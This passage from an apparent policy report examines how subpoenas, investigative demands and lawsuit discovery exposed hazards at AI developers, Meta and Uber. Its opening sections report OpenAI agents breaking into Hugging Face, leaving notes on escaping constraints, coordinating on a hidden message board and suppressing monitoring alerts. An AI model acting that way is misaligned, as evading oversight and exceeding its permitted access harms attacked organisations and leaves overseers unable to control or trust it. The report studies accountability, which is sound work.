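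The request for names could help investigators a lot, because they would learn whom to question about faults that nobody wrote down. But OpenAI would have to compile the list, so its managers would see who had complained. Employees who expect their names to go to a state government may also raise fewer concerns. The August letter asked OpenAI not to punish "protected whistleblowing activity", but a worried message to a colleague may not legally count as whistleblowing.

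OpenAI had at least one good argument for resisting. Alabama was using its consumer protection law, but The Next Web notes that none of the requests mentions Alabama consumers or anything OpenAI did in the state. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI made that argument, or what it had handed over by the September 14 deadline.

The company responded publicly to the subpoena by promising a technical report for governments and the public. It published one on August 26, two days after Alabama announced the subpoena and nineteen days before the company's answers were due.

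California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 30, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that Bonta wanted more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose.

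Two weeks later the FTC sent its CIDs to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI replied that it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Curi's source said the agency would also send demands to outside AI organisations, which nobody has publicly named. These demands could be useful because outsiders sometimes hold records that a developer would rather not release. For example, METR quoted far more of the agents' reasoning in its private report on the break-in than OpenAI let it publish. If METR kept a copy of that report, the FTC could ask for the unpublished quotations.

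Bonta sued 47 days after serving his subpoena. He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition, which under California law includes misleading the public. By early December, no court appeared to have ruled on the case, and neither the FTC nor Alabama appeared to have published any records.

### What OpenAI told California

In the introduction to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta writes that, apart from admitting to the 80 losses of control, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. The messages contained only high-level descriptions of selected security incidents. He also accuses the company of refusing to provide details of all the incidents it knew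 about. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, quotes him as alleging that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply".

OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). So California's investigators learned of at least 53 more, about two-thirds of the total, but apparently little about what happened in them.

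It is hard to tell how alarming the number is, because a loss of control could be anything from an agent opening one forbidden web page to an agent breaking into a hospital. Some incidents were clearly serious. Bonta writes that OpenAI and others had found attacks on foreign government databases of sensitive health information, and on databases of code that many applications depend on. Agents had also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. But these are the known attacks, and the remaining incidents could be much milder or just as bad.

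OpenAI may not have disclosed the number in response to a subpoena. Bonta lists the material OpenAI produced under his subpoenas separately from its admission, so the company might have given him the number in a letter or at a meeting. Still, it presumably would not have told him without the investigation.

OpenAI disputes that it hides things. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), it said that since the break-in it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said that it had engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office, and that he was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab had found. OpenAI does not deny the figure of 80 in any of the passages that reporters quoted.

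OpenAI might also have had legitimate reasons for holding material back. Incident reports can describe weaknesses that other organisations have not yet fixed, and some of the review of the break-in may be privileged because lawyers directed at least part of it. Forty-seven days is a short time to answer a demand this broad, and an FTC investigation could take longer than that just to settle a formal objection. But none of this would explain refusing to give investigators even a basic list of incidents, if OpenAI did refuse.

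Suing gives California another way to get the records, through discovery. The case also puts public pressure on the company, probably more pressure than the penalties would. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. A court could count violations differently, perhaps by the number of people misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

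OpenAI gave an investigator a number, and within weeks that number was in headlines about a lawsuit against the company. Other developers in the same position could decide that it is safer not to count their incidents, at least where no law requires them to.

### Which facts came out first without a demand?

Most of what the public knows about the break-in came from sources other than demands to developers. The table shows who first made each main fact public, as far as the dates can show.

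| Fact | Who made it public first | When |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | July 16 |
| The agents belonged to OpenAI | OpenAI | July 21 |
| OpenAI had not noticed for about a week | Reuters, from unnamed sources | July 24 |
| An agent had earlier left notes on escaping OpenAI's constraints | Reuters, from unnamed sources | July 24 |
| The agents took more than 17,000 separate actions in the attack | Hugging Face | By August 3 |
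| Staff saw warning signs in June and let the test continue | OpenAI | August 26 |
| About 1,200 agents used a hidden message board and 700 joined the attack | METR, with OpenAI's cooperation | August |
| Six more incidents of worrying behaviour by OpenAI's models | OpenAI | September |
| Agents working inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts | OpenAI | Early October |
| OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times | California, from OpenAI's admission | November 16 |

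CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* reported the September disclosure, and Boone the one in October.

Only the last fact in the table came from an enforcer. The first fact mattered most, because without it there might have been no letter, subpoena or lawsuit. Hugging Face, a technology company, had staff who could detect an intrusion, work out what had happened and publish a detailed timeline. A school or a small clinic might never have noticed the intrusion, or might have blamed an ordinary hacker.

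According to Xinhua, OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data. Hugging Face, the victim, found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's could have concluded that no company's customers were affected.

The demands probably achieved more than the table shows. By August 26 OpenAI had received the states' letter and Alabama's subpoena, and it knew investigators might soon read its files. A company in that position has less to lose by publishing bad news, and publishing first lets it choose the wording. OpenAI's promise to send its report to "relevant government authorities" suggests it had those authorities in mind.

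But OpenAI had other reasons to publish. It had admitted its role before any attorney general wrote to it. Hugging Face's technical timeline was public, reporters had sources inside the company, and customers would have wanted an explanation. Nobody can say how much OpenAI would have left out if no demand had been possible. Anthropic offers a rough comparison, since it reported its own models' attacks on real companies on July 30, more than two months before the FTC sent it a demand. But Anthropic could have foreseen an investigation by then, given the attention OpenAI was getting.

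The public accounts still lack the staff messages about the June warnings. A demand should be most useful for getting these, because OpenAI has little reason to volunteer them and METR's researchers went to the company mainly to study the agents. Alabama's subpoena should cover the messages, and California may get them through discovery. Until either state or a court publishes them, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI's staff made a reasonable mistake or ignored a clear danger.

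### Where information was lost

A hazard must pass six steps to reach an enforcer. In OpenAI's case, the most serious failures came at two of them, finding the hazard and handing over the records.

*Finding the hazard.* OpenAI's on-call staff did not see how serious the June security alert was, and Bonta alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" for weeks. After the break-in, OpenAI searched harder and its total rose above 80. Such totals depend on how well a company searches, so a company can honestly give an enforcer a number that is too low. Anthropic's first search of its own transcripts, for example, missed a break-in from January.

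Software logged what the agents did, but what people did is less certain to have been recorded. If the on-call staff discussed the June alert by voice, Alabama would not get that conversation through its request for documents.

Records from July seem to have been preserved fairly well, apart from the gaps in the agents' transcripts. OpenAI had saved the compromised server's storage before anyone asked, and the preservation letter arrived eighteen days after Hugging Face's disclosure. It is unclear whether records of older incidents still exist. Alabama can ask about a test from 2024, but OpenAI may have deleted the logs long before it had any duty to keep them.

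Investigators made broad demands soon after they learned what had happened, but a careful lawyer could have found gaps in Alabama's wording. The state asked about intrusions into computers, misuse of credentials and notes that agents left for their successors. OpenAI's internal agents turned out to be able to suppress alerts about their own behaviour, which does not clearly fall under any of these. Alabama's request about evaluation policies would not obviously cover it either if the agents were doing ordinary work at the time.

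If Bonta is right, California lost most of the detail when OpenAI handed over records. The state knew that more than 80 incidents had occurred and had a few dozen redacted messages about some of them. Many of those messages could have been about incidents OpenAI had already made public, in which case the subpoena added very little apart from the total.

California hasn't had to make sense of records on a large scale yet, because it received so few. If discovery produces the full transcripts, the state will probably need AI agents to read them, as METR did. Many of the details in California's complaint, such as the 700 attackers, match what METR and Hugging Face had already published. An enforcer without such reports to start from would have had a much harder time.

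### Other demands to AI developers

Other demands have brought out less. In July 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a twenty-page CID, which became public because *The Washington Post* obtained a copy. The agency asked about complaints that ChatGPT had made false and damaging statements about real people, and about a software bug that had shown some users other people's chat titles and payment details. It also asked how OpenAI assessed a model's risks before releasing it. OpenAI's answers to that question would be useful to compare with what went wrong in 2026, but more than three years after the CID, neither the company's answers nor any FTC finding appears to be public.

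In September 2025 the FTC used its study power under section 6(b) to send orders to seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions. They were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency asked how the companies test for harm to children before and after release, how they enforce age limits and how they make money from users' attention.

No report on companion chatbots appears to have come out yet. Judging by the FTC's earlier studies, one might still come, but slowly. A study of social media companies took almost four years, from the orders in December 2020 to the report in September 2024. A study of partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies took about a year. In that report, FTC staff described the terms of deals involving OpenAI and Anthropic, including some that gave the cloud companies access to sensitive technical information.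 A report on chatbots could be just as informative, but at either pace, developers would have released several new models by the time it was published.

The states have also investigated OpenAI's treatment of its users. On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general served the company with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (Reuters, 2026), citing an unnamed source, reported that the subpoena covered advertising, how OpenAI keeps users engaged, its handling of health data, its effects on minors and older people, and its internal policies. OpenAI's answers do not appear to be public.

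On October 14 a group of attorneys general sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety, and Texas filed its own suit nine days later. It isn't clear whether the June subpoena supplied any of their evidence. The states could have relied heavily on users' chats, court cases brought by families and OpenAI's advertising.

In April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced that he would subpoena OpenAI because a gunman at Florida State University had allegedly used ChatGPT to help him carry out a shooting, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reported. His office then issued subpoenas in a criminal investigation, mainly about how OpenAI handles users who threaten violence. In June, it also brought a civil case under the state's consumer protection law, blaming ChatGPT for suicides, mass shootings and addiction in children. Florida does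 not appear to have published the records it obtained, which is less surprising in a criminal investigation because prosecutors usually keep evidence secret until they bring charges.

In January 2026, after people used Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real people, the European Commission ordered his social network X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year. The order required X only to keep these records, and it has legal force under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. By contrast, the American states' letter to OpenAI mostly reminded the company of a duty it already had under the ordinary rules on evidence.

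A retention order can prevent a company from deleting records while officials decide what to ask for, but it does not reveal anything by itself. Later in January the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks before adding Grok's features to the network. The documents X kept could help answer that, but the Commission does not appear to have made any of them public.

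All of these demands, except perhaps the FTC's study, followed harm that users, victims or reporters had already noticed. Investigators asked how much the company knew and whether it could have prevented the harm. No demand to an AI developer appears to have exposed a kind of hazard unknown outside the company. California came closest when it learned of more incidents, but the Hugging Face break-in had already made that kind of incident famous.

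### Documents from private lawsuits

Private lawsuits have made more of AI developers' internal writing public than enforcers have. Companies usually hand over documents in discovery under a confidentiality order, so most stay secret. But each side attaches its best evidence to its court filings, and judges often unseal at least part of it.

*Musk v. OpenAI* is the best-known example. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company and its leaders for abandoning its nonprofit mission. In October 2025 his lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, under oath. Sutskever testified that in 2023 he had written a 52-page memo for the independent members of OpenAI's board, accusing the chief executive, Sam Altman, of a pattern of lying. He had sent it as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. Copies survived, so the lawyers could ask him about it line by line.

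The court also released private notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in 2017, years before anyone sued, about turning the nonprofit into a business. These documents show a good deal about how far OpenAI's leaders trusted one another, which matters if the public has to rely on their judgement about safety. They contain much less about what any particular model could do. Musk's lawyers were trying to prove a broken promise, so they had little reason to look for failed safety tests.

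Copyright cases have produced similar material about training data. Authors who sued Meta obtained messages in which employees discussed downloading pirated books, and one engineer wrote that doing so from a company laptop "doesn't feel right". They also obtained a note that the use of a pirate library had been approved after the question went up to "MZ", presumably Mark Zuckerberg. Alabama hopes to find the same kind of record at OpenAI, showing both employees' doubts and the decision to go ahead.

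In New York, authors suing OpenAI discovered that it had deleted two collections of pirated books in 2022, before the lawsuits began. OpenAI first explained that it had stopped using them, then claimed that its reasons were privileged. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to hand over communications with its in-house lawyers about the deletion. She held that a company can't offer a reason and then claim privilege to stop anyone from checking it. By the same reasoning, if OpenAI publicly explained why it had deleted the logs of a dangerous test, it might have to show in a safety investigation what its lawyers had written about the decision.

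Private plaintiffs sometimes have good evidence before they sue. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI after finding his long conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. They could quote the chatbot in their first court filing without demanding anything from OpenAI. Outsiders have no such record of a test inside a laboratory unless an agent escapes and leaves traces on someone else's computers, as one did at Hugging Face.

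## What did Meta do once its research on children could be demanded?

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the closest documented parallel to an AI lab that studies the dangers of its own product. It employed social scientists to study how its apps affected users, including teenagers. In 2021 an employee leaked some of their work, and state attorneys general soon wanted the rest. Several of the researchers say that company lawyers then began deciding what they could study and how they could describe it.

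### What the researchers had found

Frances Haugen, a product manager at the company, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to *The Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing stories about them in September 2021. According to a 2019 slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. For eleven other problems, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The slide recorded what girls believed about Instagram's effects on them, which is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

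A group of attorneys general opened an investigation that November, and in October 2023 dozens of states sued. Their federal complaint alleged that Meta had received more than 1.1 million reports of Instagram users under 13 since early 2019 and had closed only a fraction of the accounts.

School districts also sued Meta, and discovery in their cases turned up a 2020 experiment code-named Project Mercury, in which Meta and the survey firm Nielsen asked selected users to deactivate Facebook for a week. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) quotes the finding, from internal documents, that these people "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison". According to the school districts, Meta then called off further work and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted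 the results. One employee privately insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, meaning how people measure themselves against others.

Meta says it stopped the research because the method was flawed, according to HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression*. That worry is reasonable, because participants knew they had left Facebook, and anyone who had read that it makes people miserable might expect to feel better without it.

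A much larger experiment that autumn, which academics ran with Meta's cooperation, found a small benefit from leaving Facebook. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, compared people who left Facebook for six weeks with people who left for only the first of those weeks. The six-week group improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. So Project Mercury may well have been right about the direction of the effect, but the effect is probably smaller than the headlines implied.

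### What former employees told the Senate

On September 9, 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee about the company's virtual reality (VR) headsets. They were among six current and former employees who had made disclosures to Congress. The group's central claim, according to AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025), was that after 2021 Meta used lawyers to screen, edit and sometimes veto sensitive safety research.

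In *Statement of Cayce Savage*, Savage (2025) says that Meta gave her a "legal counterpart" who told her what she could study and checked that her reports would not create "risk" if they became public. She was the first researcher whose whole job was to find out whether the VR software was safe for children. Yet she could not tell the senators what percentage of children had been harmed, because Meta had not allowed her to measure it.

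Sattizahn was able to measure harm at least once. *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025) reports a survey in which 44% of VR users said they had experienced harm in the previous three weeks. The most common kind was rudeness (39% of users), but 14% reported physical sexual advances. Harm had caused anxiety or stress for 47% of women and 23% of men. Sattizahn says Meta then removed the questions about emotional harm from his research because it considered the answers too "risky" to know, and told him to describe the problem as one for the whole industry.

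Sattizahn's most serious allegation is that Meta destroyed evidence. During research in Germany, a teenage boy said that strangers had sexually propositioned him and his younger brother in VR. According to PBS News' *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2025), Sattizahn said that his supervisor ordered the recording deleted and that the final report left out the boy's account.

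The employees also supplied documents. A week after the hearing, ten members of the U.S. Senate (2025) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, citing more than a dozen exhibits. Their letter describes a "Social Issues Protocol", which required extra review for research on subjects such as suicide, bullying and eating disorders. Researchers could not ask teenagers questions that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image, the subject of the leaked slide. Meta's lawyers reportedly cited "regulatory concerns" and the risk to the company's reputation when they turned down proposals.

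Meta called the allegations a false narrative stitched together from a few examples. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies connected with its VR division since the start of 2022, on subjects including young people's safety and well-being. It also pointed out that privacy law requires companies to delete data they collect from children under 13 without a parent's consent. That could explain why a supervisor wanted the German recording deleted, but not why the report omitted what the boy had said, since a researcher could have described it without identifying him.

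### The fight over the lawyers' advice

Attorneys general rarely see what a company's lawyers told its researchers. The District of Columbia's attorney general did because the records Meta produced in the District's lawsuit included four documents describing such advice. When the District pointed them out, Meta claimed privilege and demanded them back.

On October 23, 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia ruled that Meta could not withhold four documents. The *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes messages between researchers from November 2022 to July 2023. In two of the documents, the researchers passed on advice to remove findings that showed Meta knew how vulnerable teenagers were, because government investigators could use those findings. A third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign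 research on teenagers' mental health because of lawsuits. The fourth was about a presentation on harmful content that the researchers planned to give to executives.

Williams applied the exception for advice that furthers a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice meant to obscure its liability, but she did not decide whether it had done so. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

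In January 2026 two California courts examined the same four documents and reached the opposite conclusion from Williams. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta, summarises their reasons. The federal court had sworn statements from the employees, which Williams had declined to consider, and it found that versions of the research from before and after the advice still existed. The state court in Los Angeles held that privilege covers advice about the direction of future research, how to characterise it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation.

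Meta asked the District's highest court to overturn Williams's ruling, and the court refused in July 2026. MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) quotes the court as saying it could step in only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion, so the refusal was not quite an endorsement. In California, the federal magistrate judge ordered Meta to produce the original version of a slide deck that its lawyers had wanted changed, but let it withhold the lawyers' messages, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

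The California approach works fairly well once someone has written a finding down, because investigators can compare the drafts. It does nothing about a study that lawyers stop before it starts. A lawyer in California can confidentially advise a company not to look into a hazard, and investigators will then have no draft to demand.

### The 2026 trials

Meta lost twice in front of juries in early 2026. In Los Angeles, in the first of California's coordinated state cases to reach trial, jurors found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman with products designed to keep her hooked, and awarded $6 million. In New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of its apps, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). In August a New Mexico court added $567 million to address the harm to young people,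 as CBS News' *New Mexico court orders Meta and Instagram to pay $567M* (2026) reported. (A $25 billion penalty that New Mexico won in October came from a separate case about privacy.)

The other states' case went to trial in Oakland that August and settled in its second week. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the main agreement, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, is worth up to $17.1 billion. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. Together, the settlements equal about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue. Because the District joined the settlement, a court might never decide whether Meta followed its lawyers' advice.

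It is hard to say how much the internal research contributed, because jurors don't publish their reasons and a settlement doesn't include any. In Oakland the states relied partly on internal figures to argue that Meta had misled the public. According to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026), the states accused Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, of promoting a feature called "Take a Break" when very few teenagers used it. New Mexico also had evidence from its own investigators, who had set up accounts posing as children and recorded what strangers sent them.

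The school districts' brief gives a rough idea of what each company's files held. The *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025) devotes twelve pages to what Meta knew about harm, seven to what TikTok knew, six to Snap and three to YouTube. These counts are only weak evidence that companies suffer for doing research. The brief also devotes 35 pages to Meta's alleged failure to take reasonable care, against 16 to 21 for each of the others, so the school districts may simply have concentrated on Meta. And Google, which owns YouTube, lost in Los Angeles even though the brief has the fewest pages on what YouTube knew.

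### Did legal exposure cause the change?

Legal exposure very probably affected some of Meta's research. The best evidence is the four D.C. documents, in which researchers described lawyers trying to remove findings and block studies because of investigators and lawsuits. It is much less clear whether legal exposure reduced the total amount of research, and Meta had other motives.

One possible reason for the new controls was fear of leaks. Savage says that managers presented them as a way to keep researchers from being part of any future "leaks". The controls followed Haugen's disclosure, but the states' investigation also began within about two months of it, so the timing doesn't show which prompted the controls. Savage also recalls that the scrutiny kept getting tighter, and doubts that she could have published her early 2022 reports a year later. Federal judges had combined the private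 lawsuits into one proceeding in October 2022, so the tightening may have been a response to litigation. But this is one person's recollection, and Meta was also laying off thousands of people in those months.

Public relations mattered too. Meta dropped Project Mercury in or soon after 2020, and the reason it gave internally was about the media. It probably did so before Haugen's leak, which would mean it was willing to abandon unwelcome research before the states had begun investigating. Sometimes the motive was growth. Sattizahn says leaders told him they had opened Horizon Worlds, Meta's main VR app, to people on phones and computers to "boost user engagement", without any safety research.

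Outside pressure also led Meta to do some things it had neglected. Savage says Meta built parental controls for VR only because of regulators, eight years after it bought the headset maker Oculus. Her own position dated from 2022. The earlier model of testing would roughly predict this. Officials and parents expected parental controls, so Meta had a reason to build them, whereas a count of sexually propositioned children would have been damaging and hard to act on.

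The law on children's data gave Meta a particular reason not to count its users under 13. Savage explains that Meta would have to remove any child it acknowledged was under that age. She says it avoided collecting the figures and then said in 2023 that it had no record of large numbers of underage users. Knowing about these users would itself have been a legal problem for Meta, and a demand for records would only have made that knowledge easier to prove.

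Meta's log of research proposals could do much to separate these causes. The senators asked for the part covering every proposal about minors under the Social Issues Protocol, with the reasons for any refusal or change. If the leak was responsible, refusals should have jumped in late 2021 on every embarrassing subject. If lawsuits were responsible, refusals should have risen again in late 2022, mostly on the subjects in dispute. Cost-cutting would also have reduced harmless research, such as studies of which menu people find easier to use. Meta's figure of nearly 180 approved studies can't settle the question without the number it refused or narrowed. Records from TikTok and Snap would also help, since both faced similar lawsuits without a leak on Haugen's scale.

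### How far does this apply to AI developers?

Meta could sell headsets without knowing how many children had been propositioned by strangers. An AI developer would find it harder to sell an agent without knowing whether it deletes customers' files, and its engineers need transcripts to fix that fault. Developers would probably keep testing for such faults even if their lawyers objected.

Other AI research is much more like Meta's, because a company can sell a chatbot without finding out whether lonely users come to depend on it or whether long conversations make delusions worse. Families and attorneys general are already suing over such harms, so lawyers have the same reasons to discourage the research. Tests of whether a model will help with biological weapons fall in between. Ordinary customers don't need them, but a developer that has publicly promised safeguards needs to know whether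 they work.

Even where testing continues, lawyers could limit who reads the results. Sattizahn says Meta's law enforcement team looked into the use of its camera glasses in the 2025 New Year's attack in New Orleans, but that internal restrictions kept the team from sharing its findings with the people designing future glasses. An AI lab that restricted its incident reports in the same way would still have to produce them on demand, unless they were privileged, but its engineers might build the next model without reading them.

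Sattizahn also alleges that Meta had outside contractors hold reports of harm to users so that it could claim not to know about them. If an AI developer did the same, an enforcer that knew which contractor to ask could demand the records from it directly, as the FTC reportedly planned to do with outside AI organisations.

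## What does privacy enforcement show?

Privacy law is the closest precedent for overseeing AI developers through demands, and it covers many more companies than Meta's case. The United States has never had a general federal privacy law, only narrower ones for matters such as health records, credit and children's data. Since the late 1990s the FTC has policed most of the rest under the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, by investigating companies after complaints or news reports. The agency can send the same kind of demand that it sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. Users can't see how a company stores their data or how a lab tests its models, so investigators in both fields depend on the company's own records.

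The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Instead, it negotiates an order, often lasting twenty years, and can seek fines if the company breaks it. American privacy enforcement has also never relied on demands for records alone. Since 2003, California has required companies to tell people when their data is stolen, and by 2018 every state had a similar law.

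### Did uncertain enforcement make companies more careful?

In *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Bamberger and Mulligan studied how American companies managed privacy in practice, which nobody had examined at length since 1994. They interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers had named as leaders in the field. These officers described the FTC as a reason to do more than the law plainly required, though critics called American privacy law weak and incomplete. Because the agency decided case by case what was unfair or deceptive, a company couldn't assume it was safe after completing a checklist. It had to work out what its customers would object to, which gave privacy officers an argument for a say in product decisions.

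Bamberger and Mulligan then extended the work to Europe. They told the law professor Solove, in an interview for his blog, that they had spoken to privacy officers in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom, as well as to engineers and regulators. In their book *Privacy on the Ground* (2024, first published in 2015), they found the strongest corporate practices in the United States and Germany, where the rules were more ambiguous. Companies in France and Spain, where the rules were more detailed, concentrated on compliance procedures.

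This is some of the best evidence that the prospect of an investigation can improve what a company does internally. But the German result is weaker support for relying on demands alone. German law had long required many companies to appoint a data protection officer, so Germany combined vague standards with a firm duty to have someone in charge of meeting them.

Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, was much more pessimistic. He interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at firms that sell compliance software, watched product demonstrations, and read the industry's blogs and webinars. He found that "mere symbols of compliance" were replacing real protection. He argues that a vague law leaves companies to decide what compliance means. Their staff interpret it as avoiding legal risk, and produce policies, training courses and audits that show they have tried. Regulators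 and courts then accept these as evidence of compliance, partly because the law gives them little else to measure a company against. For instance, an FTC order might require encryption that meets "industry standards", which the industry sets itself.

Waldman doesn't blame the privacy staff. He told the TeachPrivacy blog that many of them care about privacy but work inside companies that co-opt them. His critics say he goes too far. He counted impact assessments, in which a company writes down the risks of a planned use of data, as "window dressing". Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) quoted a privacy expert who called it "a false conclusion" that assessments don't work.

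Both accounts could be right, because they describe different people and somewhat different things. Bamberger and Mulligan chose leading privacy officers, who had the most influence in their companies and perhaps some reason to describe their programmes favourably. Waldman also spoke to the engineers who build products and the vendors who sell ready-made compliance. Uncertain enforcement might lead a company with a strong privacy officer to redesign a product, while a less committed competitor buys a ready-made programme. Neither study compared how often companies with different programmes lost or misused people's data, so neither shows how many companies fall into each group.

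An investigator may find it hard to tell a privacy assessment that changed a product from one that was only paperwork. Suppose two companies plan apps that track users' locations. At the first, the privacy officer persuades the engineers to delete the data after a day. At the second, a lawyer fills in a purchased form after the engineers have finished. Both can answer a demand with a ten-page assessment that lists the risks and calls them acceptable. The investigator would need the engineers' messages, or earlier versions of the design, to see that only the first assessment changed the app. An AI lab's safety assessments could be just as hard to judge from the final document.

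### How Uber hid a second breach

Uber's case shows how a carefully worded demand can fail. In May 2014 an intruder accessed the names and licence numbers of about 50,000 drivers, using a digital key that an Uber employee had accidentally posted on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Uber discovered the breach that September and, after investigating, told the drivers, the FTC and the state attorneys general.

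On May 21, 2015, the FTC sent Uber a civil investigative demand, according to facts Uber admitted in its *Non-Prosecution Agreement* with the U.S. Attorney's Office. One question required details of "any Breach or suspected breach", including what data outsiders could have seen and whom Uber had told. The demand covered the period from January 2014 until Uber had fully complied, so it also applied to breaches that had not happened yet when the FTC sent it.

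Uber's new chief security officer, Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, supervised many of the answers. On November 4, 2016, he testified to the FTC under oath about how Uber protected its data. Ten days later, hackers who had broken into the same cloud storage emailed him. They had used stolen passwords to read Uber's private code on GitHub, found another key in it, and downloaded about 57 million user records, including about 600,000 driver's licence numbers.

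Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws and normally paid no more than $10,000. In return, the hackers signed a confidentiality agreement that falsely stated they had taken no data. According to *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Sullivan told a subordinate that the story outside the security group was to be that "this investigation does not exist."

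Most of the six steps from a hazard to an enforcer had gone well. The FTC had asked the right question, and Uber knew about the breach because the hackers had announced it. Sullivan's team confirmed the theft of licence numbers within about a day and recorded its work in a shared log. Someone commented there that Sullivan "was just deposed on this specific topic", and Sullivan wrote that the breach might "play very badly based on previous assertions". The log survived, and prosecutors later used it at his trial.

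The failure came when Uber had to answer the FTC. Sullivan did not tell the Uber lawyers writing the response about the theft. In December 2016 he received their draft, which stated that Uber had encrypted all new database backups since August 2014. The hackers had just stolen an unencrypted backup made after that date, but he didn't correct the draft, and the lawyers sent it. Uber had made the same claim before the hackers' email arrived, when it may have been an honest mistake. In April 2017 the lawyers asked the FTC to close the investigation.

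The FTC refused to close the case, but it didn't discover the second breach. In August 2017 it announced a proposed settlement. The accompanying complaint alleged that Uber had kept unencrypted data in its cloud storage until about March 2015, but Uber had actually done so for at least twenty months longer.

The breach was exposed after a change of management. Dara Khosrowshahi became Uber's chief executive in August 2017 and soon asked Sullivan for a briefing. Sullivan's team prepared a summary, but he removed important details before sending it on. Uber investigated further, and on November 21, just over a year after the hackers' email, Khosrowshahi fired Sullivan and announced the breach. Disclosing it was easier for Khosrowshahi because he had played no part in the cover-up. Sullivan had told the previous chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed the agreement. If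 Kalanick had stayed, the FTC might have finalised its settlement without learning about the breach.

Nearly every state already required companies to notify people whose licence numbers had been stolen, so a rule set in advance also failed here. An executive who is willing to break the law can ignore both a duty to report and an investigator's demand for records.

The FTC withdrew the first settlement and proposed a stricter one in April 2018. The new settlement required Uber to give the agency every outside audit of its privacy programme, instead of only the first, and to keep certain bug bounty records. Uber also had to tell the FTC about any future breach that it was legally required to report to another American government body. The FTC did not fine Uber, but the company paid $148 million to settle with all fifty states and the District of Columbia. Federal prosecutors agreed not to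 charge Uber, partly because its new managers had disclosed the breach voluntarily.

### Sullivan's conviction and appeal

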